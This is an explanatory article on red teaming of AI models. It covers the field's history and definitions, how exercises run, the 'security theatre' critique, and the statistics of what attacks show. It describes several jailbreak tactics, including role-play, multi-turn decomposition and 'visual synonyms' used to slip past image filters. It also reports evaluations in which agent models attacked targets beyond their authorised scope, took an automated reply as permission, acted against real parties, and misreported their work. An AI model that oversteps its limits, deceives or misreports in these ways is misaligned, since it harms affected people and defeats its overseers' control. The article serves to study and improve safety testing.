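# Red Teaming and Shared Best Practices in Assessing AI Model Safety: What They Establish and What They Leave Open

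## What red teaming is and how it came to be used on AI models

Red teaming is structured adversarial testing in which people, or programs they run, try to make a system fail in ways that matter for safety or security. In artificial intelligence, the target is usually a language model, a neural network that has learned from very large amounts of text to reply to a user's input, called a prompt. A red teamer writes prompts that might get the model to produce something its developer never wants it to, such as working instructions for a weapon or a stranger's bank details, and records which ones work. Developers red-team their models before release, and governments and independent groups also organise exercises.

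A model is the trained network, and a system is the model together with its filters, standing instructions, tools and monitoring. An attack may therefore succeed against a model alone but fail against the system. A safeguard is any measure that should stop a system from giving harmful help or acting harmfully, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or filtering out certain outputs. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Most of the effort goes into frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The organisations that test them have begun to develop shared best practices by agreeing on definitions and procedures and exchanging findings. Regulators and users mostly want to learn from these tests whether a system is trustworthy, meaning that it has the properties that would justify relying on it for a stated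 purpose.

### From war games to language models

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in red teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian troops and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. The method moved into computer security in the 1980s, when the National Security Agency had independent evaluators act as attackers against classified systems and report the weaknesses they found.

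Red teaming has older precedents, including the devil's advocates of the Catholic Church. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a study by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues that draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public events, sorts the inherited methods into three groups. Alternative analysis assigns someone to argue against the prevailing view. Simulation has people act out an attack or a failure. Vulnerability probes gather evidence of how a system breaks under extreme or hostile conditions. People testing language models adopted the probes but largely dropped the other two methods. One security practitioner interviewed for the study objected to the new usage of "red teaming". He said that attacking models had never been his job, and that as a red teamer he told people they needed a risk assessment.

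Majumdar and colleagues also complain that AI red teaming has become too narrow. A red team in the older sense would ask, before anyone wrote code, whether the problem called for AI at all and how someone might misuse the product. Most AI red teams instead receive a finished model and try to break it. One advantage of this narrower approach is that testers can record a prompt and its reply, and someone else can try the prompt again.

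Microsoft formed an AI red team in 2018 and, as Singh and colleagues recount, expanded its work from security flaws to include offensive and false output. Large language models became a regular target in 2022, and two papers from that year show the two ways of attacking them in bulk. One way is to use people. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic hired crowdworkers to provoke harmful replies, let them decide what counted as harmful, and published a dataset of 38,961 attacks. Because the workers had limited time, they kept returning to the kinds of harm that were easiest to produce, a weakness that Feffer, Sinha and colleagues point out in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024).

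Perez and colleagues at DeepMind used one language model to attack another in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). *What is Red Teaming?*, a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of frontier developers, summarises the procedure. One model writes questions that seem likely to provoke a bad answer, the target (a chat version of DeepMind's Gopher) answers them, and an automatic classifier picks out the harmful answers. The researchers then trained the question-writing model on the questions that had succeeded. Its questions provoked offensive replies at least as well as questions people had written for earlier studies. As Feffer and colleagues note, such classifiers learn from existing collections of offensive dialogue, which cover only some kinds of offence, so this method cannot detect harms that its classifier does not recognise.

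OpenAI relied on experts instead to red team GPT-4. Starting in August 2022, it recruited 41 outside researchers and professionals in fields including chemistry, biorisk, nuclear risk, law, education and healthcare. Microsoft, which planned to build GPT-4 into its Bing search engine, had more than 20 of its own specialists explore the raw model and later had more than 50 attack the Bing chatbot in weekly rounds. The second group worked from a list of known risks and still found new ones, which suggests that testing a model is no substitute for testing a product built on it.

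### Two definitions from October 2023

By October 2023 red teaming was part of American policy but had no settled meaning. President Biden's executive order on AI that month, since revoked by his successor, defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" in AI, often under controlled conditions and together with the developer. Under the order, dedicated teams most often do the work and "adopt adversarial methods" to find flaws such as discriminatory output, unforeseen behaviour, limitations and risks from misuse. In the same month the Frontier Model Forum defined red teaming as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" to identify "harmful capabilities, outputs, or infrastructural threats".

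The two definitions overlap less than they seem to. The order defines red teaming as adversarial testing for almost any flaw in a system, including its "limitations". The Forum's one-sentence definition includes no adversary, but it counts harmful capabilities among the findings, so measuring what a model knows about pathogens qualifies even if nobody has had to bypass a safeguard. The Forum also treats fixing flaws and repeating the tests as part of the process, while the order's definition covers only finding them.

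Feffer and colleagues list what the order left open: which failures a red team can realistically catch, who besides the developer should take part and with what resources, how to document and report the findings, and whether red teaming alone is enough to judge safety. The Forum's paper leaves much the same gaps, and it sets no threshold of harm and no minimum of effort. Its four case studies have little in common except that they are all called red teaming. Three cover work on Gopher, GPT-4 and Bing, and the fourth describes how Anthropic spent six months and more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts. The paper itself calls red teaming "more art than science". Under either definition, a company could report a red-team exercise whether it lasted an afternoon or six months.

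### One exercise from start to finish

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company plans work with outside testers. This is a developer's account of its own procedure, but it is more specific than most, and the GPT-4 exercise fits its steps well.

A red-teaming exercise starts from a threat model, a statement of who attacks, what they want, what access and resources they have, and what counts as success. A threat model for a system like GPT-4 might describe a person with some laboratory training and an ordinary account who wants a synthesis route for a toxic chemical, and who succeeds if a chemist judges the route workable. OpenAI's practice is looser. For each area of testing, Ahmad and colleagues want an answer to the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?", and for GPT-4 the company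 began with a hypothesis about which areas carried the highest risk. OpenAI's own staff usually make the first selection of areas, since they know the early test results, and outside experts may then widen or sharpen the selection.

The areas to be tested determine which testers are needed. Testing GPT-4 required people who knew about the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the risk that a model might act autonomously or seek power, while testing DALL-E 3, which generates images, required people who knew about misinformation and about bias in pictures. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers have to read harmful material and think like adversaries, which can distress them, and that those with their own research or business interests get an early look at an unreleased product.

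OpenAI distinguishes four levels of access for testers: an unreleased model without safeguards, one with some safeguards, one with safeguards on both the model and the surrounding system, and the released product. Testing a model without safeguards can reveal its underlying abilities, but such models are awkward to use and may not show everything they can do, and the findings may not apply to the product. The released product has all its protections, including account monitoring and suspension, but the public already has access to it. GPT-4's testers had early versions and versions with safeguards still under development. The interface also matters, because testers with programmatic access can send prompts in bulk, while those using the consumer product see something closer to what users will see. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, would be another reason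 to keep the test close to ordinary use.

Testers then receive instructions that describe the model and its safeguards, list the priority areas, and explain how to record results. OpenAI keeps these instructions open-ended for exploratory work and prescribes the areas and threat models for structured work. Feffer and colleagues see an unresolved trade-off, because specific instructions steer people towards the harms the organiser already had in mind, while vague ones may produce findings with little bearing on real use.

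A tester asks for something forbidden, the model refuses, and the tester tries again by recasting the request as a scene in a story or breaking it into innocent-looking pieces over several turns. An adaptive attack is one that someone designs or adjusts to beat the particular defence under test. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's worst behaviour or its full ability, and the amount of it varies enormously between exercises. An exercise that finds no failure has a null result. OpenAI ran several rounds of red teaming on GPT-4 as it added new layers of protection.

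A person, a rule or another model judges whether an attack succeeded. OpenAI's testers submit the prompt and reply with a category, a severity rating and often the reasons for the rating. The company then decides whether any of its policies covers the case and whether the reply violates it. The testers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable. The attack success rate is the share of attack goals, or of attempts, that the judge counts as successful. Judging gets harder as models improve, because a reader needs more knowledge to tell a dangerous chemistry answer from a plausible but useless one.

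OpenAI summarised the GPT-4 results in the model's system card, a public document released with the model. It reduced many of the risks through technical changes, policy and enforcement, and acknowledged that some remained. DALL-E 3 provides a more detailed example of repair and retesting. Open-ended testing had exposed gaps around misleading images, sexually explicit content and self-harm. OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the testers' own, then used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the language model that passes requests to DALL-E 3 refused each bad prompt or rewrote it sufficiently. The company can easily repeat this check, which covers the kinds of attack the testers thought of, on later versions.

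### Who tests, and what they find

The testers in the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied included hand-picked experts, crowds, and language models. The crowds worked under time limits and could use the models only through a programming interface. Experts had far more time and sometimes had access to versions without safeguards. These conditions affect the findings as much as the testers' skill does.

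In August 2023, three groups, AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence, ran a public red-teaming exercise at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Mislove (2023), writing as a White House science official in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, described it as the first public event of its kind. The organisers' press release, Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, reports that 2,244 people took part over two and a half days, exchanging 164,208 messages in 17,469 conversations with models from eight developers. Each participant had 50 minutes to complete as many as possible of 21 challenges, presented in random order. The challenges included getting a model to do a sum wrong, vouch for a landmark that does not exist, and declare one group of people less valuable than others. Independent judges awarded points, and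 the top three scorers each won a graphics processor worth about $4,500. Michigan Public's *What happens when thousands of hackers try to break AI chatbots* (2023) describes how one participant, Ben Bowman, tricked a chatbot into revealing a credit card number it was supposed to keep secret.

Participants averaged about eight conversations each and nine messages per conversation. That is enough to catch a model in a false statement but far too little to establish whether it could help someone culture a pathogen. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the summary of the organisers' report, which says the most successful strategies were hard to tell from ordinary use: asking the model to play a role or write a story, or speaking with authority on a subject until it agreed. A panel of specialists might have missed this pattern,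 from which the organisers inferred that users may talk a model into a false answer by accident. The organisers also acknowledged that the conversations carried no vendor label, and that some vendors had supplied research models with little safety training while others had supplied whole systems with extra protection. The event therefore offers no basis for ranking the eight.

In Anthropic's biosecurity project, staff taught a few experts how to jailbreak the models and gave them an interface without the usual monitoring. The experts found that the models could sometimes produce accurate, detailed knowledge at an expert's level, though not often in most areas. Such a result depends on having testers who can recognise that knowledge, and on who picks them. Feffer and colleagues add that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release, because that would conflict with its employer's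 interests, and that an external team is freer to recommend it but usually can't enforce it.

### Red teaming and its neighbours

Several other kinds of test are sometimes called red teaming. The table shows how they usually differ.

| Activity | What the testers do | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Search for failures and change the attack as the system responds | Examples of failures and the inputs that caused them |
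| Benchmark | Put a fixed set of items to every model and score the answers in the same way | A score that allows comparison |
| Capability evaluation | Measure what a model can do when it performs at its best | An estimate of ability at some kind of task |
| Uplift study | Compare people who have the system with people who have only other means | A difference in what the two groups achieve |
| Penetration test | Look for exploitable weaknesses in a defined technical target | A list of weaknesses and the risk from each |
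| Audit | Check a system or an organisation against a standard | A finding that it does or does not conform |

Practitioners told Singh and colleagues that benchmarks had not sufficed because a generative model can produce an almost unlimited range of outputs in response to unpredictable inputs, and nobody can write test items in advance for harms that nobody has imagined. Red teaming is less clearly distinct from capability evaluation. According to the summary of a December 2024 workshop on AI testing held by CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, people often use the two terms interchangeably. This confusion is a problem because a model's capabilities do not show how easy it is to jailbreak.

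Uplift is how much more a person can do with a system than with the other means available to them, and it depends on things outside the model. CSET gives the example of a cyberattacker, whose gain from a language model varies with their existing skill, how they use the model, and the network they attack. Red teaming the model alone may imitate the attacker's skill and habits, but it leaves out the network. Singh and colleagues describe red teaming in the security sense as broader than penetration testing because it also examines an organisation's people and procedures. By that standard, much AI red teaming is closer to a penetration test of a model. Feffer and colleagues cite an older warning from Wood and Duggan that red teaming "is not an audit" and that treating it as one may lead people to share less about possible vulnerabilities.

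Some common cases are hard to classify. Suppose a developer automatically runs a list of known jailbreak prompts against each new model. OpenAI's account would call this automated red teaming, a category in which Ahmad and colleagues include prompts from templates and grading by classifier. Under the definitions used here, it is a benchmark with hostile content, because the red teaming happened when somebody discovered the prompts, and the automated run doesn't adapt to the model's defences. The program that Perez and colleagues built, by contrast, wrote new questions and learned from the ones that worked. The label affects how readers should interpret the result, because a good score on a fixed list shows resistance to attacks the developer already knew, not necessarily to new ones.

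An open competition with prizes qualifies as red teaming more easily, because contestants keep adapting their attacks. However, they are trying to score points, so the scoring rules take the place of a threat model, and changing the rules changes the activity. In CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, Colin Shea-Blymyer, who won the grand prize for the best single submission, explains that the organisers of the 2024 event asked for flaws that the model card, a sort of nutrition label for a model, had not captured. *To Err is AI* (2024), a paper on the event, presents it as an attempt to learn from the way security researchers report flaws. Contestants still searched for failures, but they compared what they found with a written claim about the model, somewhat as an auditor would. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* welcomed the emphasis on process and rigour.

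The hardest case to classify is a group of experts exploring a model with no attacker in mind, as in Microsoft's first round on GPT-4. Feffer and colleagues remark that some early work called red teaming aimed more at understanding a model's abilities than at stressing it. Participants at CSET's workshop generally considered adversarial methods essential, though some researchers disagree. Singh and colleagues read OpenAI's GPT-4 system card as acknowledging that "stress-testing" or "boundary-testing" may be the better word for part of what the term now covers. The sensible test seems to be whether the experts are trying to make the system fail. If so, they are red teaming, even when the likely victim is an ordinary user and no attacker is involved. If they only want to know what the system can do, they are evaluating its capabilities. Testers of GPT-4o's speech mode, for example, found that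 the model would sometimes answer in an imitation of the user's own voice without the user intending it. Testers working from a threat model with an attacker might never have found this safety failure.

### The charge of security theatre

Feffer and colleagues accuse red teaming, as public documents describe it, of being security theatre, meaning that it makes people feel safer without making them much safer. Their evidence is a survey of 104 research papers and six exercises (on Bing Chat, GPT-4, Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and at DEF CON 2023). Organisers had published concrete examples of harmful behaviour for only three of the six exercises, and none had fully reported the cost. All six exercises found problems, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Developers published so little about their repairs that outsiders often could not tell whether the problems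 had been dealt with. When researchers reported jailbreaks to companies, the jailbreaks mostly persisted.

The authors also think the papers they surveyed put effort in the wrong place. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with harms that people reasonably disagree about, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that nobody would defend, such as leaks of private data. Another 14 covered both kinds, and two covered neither. This part of the argument is weaker than the rest because others might sort the harms differently. For example, the authors put bomb-building instructions in the disputed group, partly because such information is already public.

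Feffer and colleagues conclude that offering red teaming as an answer to every regulatory concern "verges on security theater". Comments that companies and others sent to the US standards agency NIST give the charge some support, since even firms with experience of red teaming asked for a clearer definition and concrete guidance. Feffer and colleagues admit that their evidence is limited, because they chose their cases from public reports and news stories, and developers may do better work in private. Still, participants in CSET's December 2024 workshop agreed that the field had no best practices for red teaming yet.

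Red teaming may still be useful for discovering problems, even if it doesn't certify that a model is safe. The best evidence for this comes from Feffer and colleagues themselves. In all six of their cases, red teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. OpenAI reports a similar finding from its DALL-E image generators. Testers got sexually explicit pictures past the filters by using "visual synonyms", indirect descriptions that yield much the same image, and the company strengthened the safeguards before release. Ahmad and colleagues write that red teaming is no panacea and that it needs thresholds set by outsiders and accountability for the risks it uncovers. A developer can include red-teaming findings as one item among many in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

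On this view, the problem lies more in how companies announce red teaming than in the testing itself. CSET says that when a company promises to red-team a model "for safety", it means that it will try to measure how safe the model is, but the public takes it to mean that the model will be safe afterwards. Feffer and colleagues propose a list of questions to settle before, during and after an exercise. They also propose that any public report state at least what resources the exercise used, whether it met goals set in advance, what fixes followed, and what other evaluations the model went through. Readers could then at least judge how thoroughly the testers had looked for problems.

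## What a successful attack establishes

When a red team reports that an attack worked, readers tend to conclude that the system is unsafe. Suppose a tester has got a chatbot to write out a synthesis route for a toxic chemical. To get from that reply to a verdict on the system, a reader has to accept five premises:

1. The model did produce the reply, and other people can get it to do so again.
2. The judge was right to count the reply as harmful.
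3. A realistic attacker could have done what the tester did.
4. The reply would help that attacker do harm.
5. No other safeguard would have stopped the attack.

If one of these is false, the verdict no longer follows, though usually some weaker conclusion does.

### From one reply to an unsafe system

A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt may bring a refusal on one try and a full answer on the next. To repeat a finding, someone else needs the prompt, the model version, its settings and standing instructions, and any tools it had. Outsiders seldom get all this. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) criticize many red-teaming campaigns for being conducted in private and producing only terse summaries, which leave little or no chance of reproducing them.

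A genuine record of a failure proves that the failure is possible, even if nobody can repeat it. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a system never gives out synthesis routes, regardless of any assumptions about attackers or harm. However, a finding that nobody can repeat does not show how often the failure happens, and the developer cannot use it to check a repair. A low success rate also offers little protection when attempts are easy to make. If a prompt gets through once in 10,000 independent tries on average, someone who sends it 10,000 times has about a 63% chance of at least one success.

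A successful attack establishes less if the judge was wrong to count it as a success. If a second chemist finds that the route would not work, the tester has shown that the model tried to comply with a request it should have refused, but not that it can produce a working route. Such errors also distort success rates. A judge may instead apply the wrong rule. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, argue that no single definition of harmful output fits every model, because a tool for novelists may reasonably allow a scene that a maths tutor for children should not. They want testers to work from the safety specification of a particular product, so that everyone knows in advance what counts as a breach. If the specification allows the reply, the safeguards worked as their designers intended, though the tester may have found a fault in the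 specification.

Wang and colleagues want the threat model to specify how many attackers there are and whether they can keep probing. They consider an attack on a commercial chatbot unrealistic if it needs unlimited queries, because the company may ban the account or patch the weakness. If anyone can download a model's weights (the numbers set during training), attackers have little need for a clever prompt, because they can generally remove the safeguards outright. An unrealistic attack still reveals a weakness in the model. That weakness would start to matter if someone stole the weights, and a developer may want to fix it even if no one does.

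Other safeguards may also stop an attack that gets past the model. OpenAI describes its protection against cyber abuse as several layers: training the model to refuse, running classifiers across the system, and detecting and disrupting abusers afterwards. If an attack gets past the refusals but a classifier blocks it, one layer has failed and the system has still stopped the attack, though it may have less backup than its developer thought.

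Testers can also be too quick to assume that a system's other layers of protection will hold. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two vulnerabilities that experts at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The experts at first thought the product's other protections made the vulnerabilities useless to an attacker. After further analysis, they combined the two with an attack on the agent itself, and the combination worked about half the time.

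Even if all five premises hold, calling a system "unsafe" requires a standard of comparison. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported in December 2025 that it had found some way past the safeguards of every system it had tested. A successful attack alone therefore hardly distinguishes one system from another, and the effort it took is more informative. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of forbidden requests, rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models.

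### Repairing the example and repairing the class

A developer who receives a working attack can usually stop that exact attack, for instance by filtering the prompt or training the model to refuse it. But the prompt is only one of the inputs that exploit the same weakness, and the developer has not seen the others. The prompt may have worked because of its wording, its length or something earlier in the conversation. If the repair targets the wrong feature, the other inputs will still work.

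According to Wang and colleagues, chatbots trained to withstand attacks in a single message remain highly vulnerable to attacks spread over a conversation. They suspect that the harder single-message attacks exploit one-off flaws that a developer can patch quickly, whereas a long conversation gives a user more ways to undermine the safeguards. If so, a company could fix all the single-message flaws reported to it and still make little progress against attackers who use long conversations.

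Checking a repair requires new attacks. OpenAI's retest of DALL-E 3 partly met this requirement, using prompts modelled on the testers' own. A harder check would be to tell new testers what the weakness was, but not how it was repaired, and see whether they can find another way to exploit it.

### Whether the output would help anyone

A reply can be accurate, forbidden and within a real attacker's reach, and still add little to what the attacker could find in a library. In that case the tester has shown a breach of policy but not any added danger. Vaccaro and colleagues criticise red teaming on this point, writing that exercises end as soon as harmful content appears and that reports rarely include a baseline for what a motivated person could do with ordinary web search.

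Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured such a baseline in the largest public trial of its kind. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked without guidance on five tasks that together modelled reverse genetics, which means making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

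The preregistered main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus. Four people with access to models (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) did so.

The models may still have helped. With only nine completions, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a large decrease to more than a doubling. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. They calculate that, at the baseline rate they observed, the trial had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

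Their other results lean towards a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of those with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked. A later, unplanned analysis pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The interval around that estimate, 0.74 to 2.62, includes 1, which would mean no effect.

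Some details of the trial help explain why a dangerous-looking answer may not help a novice much. For the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents, and novices may not know enough to spot such errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video can show sterile technique or what healthy cells look like better than text can. A skilled attacker would be harder to mislead, so the trial sets no upper limit on what such a person might gain. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

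Vaccaro and colleagues, whose position paper appeared three weeks before the trial, want developers to measure harmful uplift routinely. They ask for at least three conditions: people with conventional tools, the model alone, and people with the model. Running the model alone shows whether people contribute anything or merely pass on its answer. (Hong and colleagues had no such condition, and for work that needs hands it would make little sense.) The proposed measure is a ratio,

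U = HAI / H

where HAI is the performance of people with the model and H that of people without it. On the main measure of Hong and colleagues' trial, U is 5.2 / 6.6, or about 0.79. If nobody succeeds unaided, H is zero and U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues would treat as a flag that the model has given people an entirely new ability. In a small trial that flag is fragile, because one lucky success in one group and none in the other would raise it. The ratio also hides scale. A rise from one in a million to five in a million and a rise from 10% to 50% both give a U of 5.

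The paper's statistical advice is more useful for reading the trial. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm, so researchers should decide on the smallest uplift that would matter, such as a fivefold one, and recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. If they find no significant difference, they should test whether the effect lies within limits they set in advance. The result of Hong and colleagues is fairly reassuring about novices using those models if the threshold is fivefold, since the interval's upper end is 2.62, but not if the threshold is twofold. Somebody has to choose the threshold on policy grounds, and that choice largely determines how to interpret the nine completions.

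Choosing the task is also difficult, because nobody can ethically run a trial of weapon-making. Vaccaro and colleagues would accept a harmless stand-in if results on it accounted for more than, say, a quarter of the variation in performance on similar tasks (an R² above 0.25). That could leave nearly three quarters unexplained, and the similar tasks would also have to be harmless.

This evidence does not settle how much current models help. The trial's participants used models from mid-2025, and GPT-5 became available to them only when the study was more than half over. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate worst-case risk at the frontier, since models, the tools built on them and people's skill in using them all keep changing. Because human trials take months, Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores and keeping human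 trials for spot checks and for cases where the forecast crosses a threshold. Their proposal includes no new measurements. Such forecasts would need data from a good number of past trials, and few exist. The largest of those trials also found that strong benchmark scores may overstate a model's usefulness in the laboratory.

### The model or the product

Attacks on a bare model and on a finished product support different conclusions, and researchers disagree about which to prioritize. Wang and colleagues at Scale AI argue for prioritizing the product, meaning the application people use, along with the monitoring and staff around it. A safe model can become dangerous once it can run code or make payments, while a company that watches for abuse and bans abusers can reduce the danger from a less safe one. They point to surveys of more than 200 safety evaluations, most of which tested models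 without considering the setting in which people would use them. CAISI's findings on ChatGPT Agent support their case, since the vulnerabilities were in the product and nobody could have found them by prompting the bare model.

In its cyber evaluations, AISI has often switched off the developer's classifiers. OpenAI explains that this is done to measure underlying capability. The argument for testing this way is that classifiers can fail and developers can change them at any time, while the same model goes into many products and may have the same weaknesses in all of them. Such tests also give early warning. AISI says it exists to reveal new behaviour in controlled evaluations, so that people can understand and address it before more capable models come into wide use.

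However, control can fail. In 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. OpenAI reported that, in the runs involving its model, the agents had live internet access and no explicit instructions about how they could use it.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI had hardened against attack. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of their target in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. These results support only limited conclusions because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human or AI defenders were responding, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI also noted that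 better tools, a bigger budget or a human guiding the agent could have improved the results, so the test was not a worst case.

Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, cautioned that the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. The centre still told organisations to revisit their risk assessments. This was reasonable, because defenders have to plan for an attacker whose model has no working safeguards before there is proof that such an attacker exists.

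Wang and colleagues write that testers should try safeguards in realistic conditions but also one at a time, because a strong safeguard may hide a weakness in another, and two that miss the same harms may add nothing to each other. Testing a model with its outer classifiers off is one of those separate tests, so it would be a mistake to report its result as a finding about the product.

### Two findings about Astra

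Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI also tested whether the model, working as an agent on a security test, would attack targets outside the scope it had been given. This failure can happen without a hostile user. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. The tests ran in a simulation, with Astra's cyber classifiers off.

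The result shows that Astra can behave this way and that, in AISI's set-up, it did so more often than its predecessors. It is harder to judge whether every such run was misconduct. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, in some cases after writing in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Unclear instructions can't be the whole explanation, though. AISI also tried stricter wording that limited the task to a list of local systems, and Astra still occasionally carried out a full attack on a simulated internet target.

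AISI concluded only that Astra could possibly attempt the same thing outside a simulation. The 29.2% figure is not an estimate of how often it would do so in ordinary use, because OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block such behaviour, and AISI named simulation awareness, a form of evaluation awareness, as the main limitation.

The finding also does not show that Astra behaves worse than Sol in general, since OpenAI's own tests ranked them the other way. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's figures, in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also reports in Astra's system card that, in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both rankings may be correct, because a model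 can respect its limits on one kind of task and overstep them on another. OpenAI released Astra and, as Socket points out, disclosed in the system card that independent evaluators had seen it attempt simulated supply-chain attacks.

On 28 September 2026, the day AISI published its findings on GPT-6 Astra, however, OpenAI said that it had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, citing its own internal testing. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, did not always report accurately what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on how it reported its work to users.

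OpenAI stopped a release because of its tests, late and at some commercial cost. None of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied had stopped a release. OpenAI's decision does not show that the model would have harmed anyone. Jain's quoted remarks also do not quantify the standard the model had to meet, so outsiders cannot tell how far short it fell or whether OpenAI would apply the same standard again.

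The decision also involved a tradeoff between persistence and staying within scope. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of stopping short, and that Jain described the balance as hard to strike. Simply making the model more cautious might have caused it to stop short again. OpenAI kept the underlying model for further work and set out to find what had caused the decline. It released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports.

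## What a failed attack establishes

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked around 1970 that testing a program can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. His example was a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. It accepts 2^54 pairs, about 18 quadrillion, and trying them all on the hardware of the day would have taken more than 10,000 years. Any feasible test would leave nearly all the pairs untried, and the circuit could fail on any of them.

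A language model accepts far more inputs than that circuit, and the same prompt may produce a different result the next time a tester tries it. No number of failed attacks can therefore prove that a safeguard never fails, although one successful attack would disprove it. Still, a developer who has tried 10,000 varied attacks without success knows more than one who has tried ten. The failed attacks make some failure rates unlikely, and fairly simple statistics can show which ones.

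### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to a fraction p of all prompts of some kind, and a tester draws n prompts of that kind at random. Each prompt has a chance of 1 − p of passing without harm, so the chance that all n pass is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the luckier the model would have to be to get through. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate at which a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the solution of

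(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so p comes to about 3/n. Statisticians know this shortcut as the rule of three.

AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, contains 520 harmful requests. If a model refuses all of them, and they are independent draws from the requests that matter, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57% at 95% confidence. A rate that high would mean about 5,700 failures in a million similar requests, though the true rate may be lower or even zero.

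A small failure rate can matter a great deal when many people use a system. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If one in a million of them sent one forbidden request a week, a failure rate of 0.57% would let about four of those 700 requests through.

Real failure rates can also be far too low for 520 prompts to detect. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply for past ChatGPT conversations and estimated that about 8.6 in 100,000 of these replies would violate its harassment policy. A random sample of 520 such replies would contain no violation about 96% of the time.

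### What aircraft software taught

Engineers who certify aircraft software faced the same problem decades earlier. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, considered flight-control programs that should fail no more than about once in a billion hours. A laboratory running 1,000 copies at once would need about 114 years to accumulate a billion hours. By the rule of three, it would need about three times as long, with no failures, to claim the target at 95% confidence.

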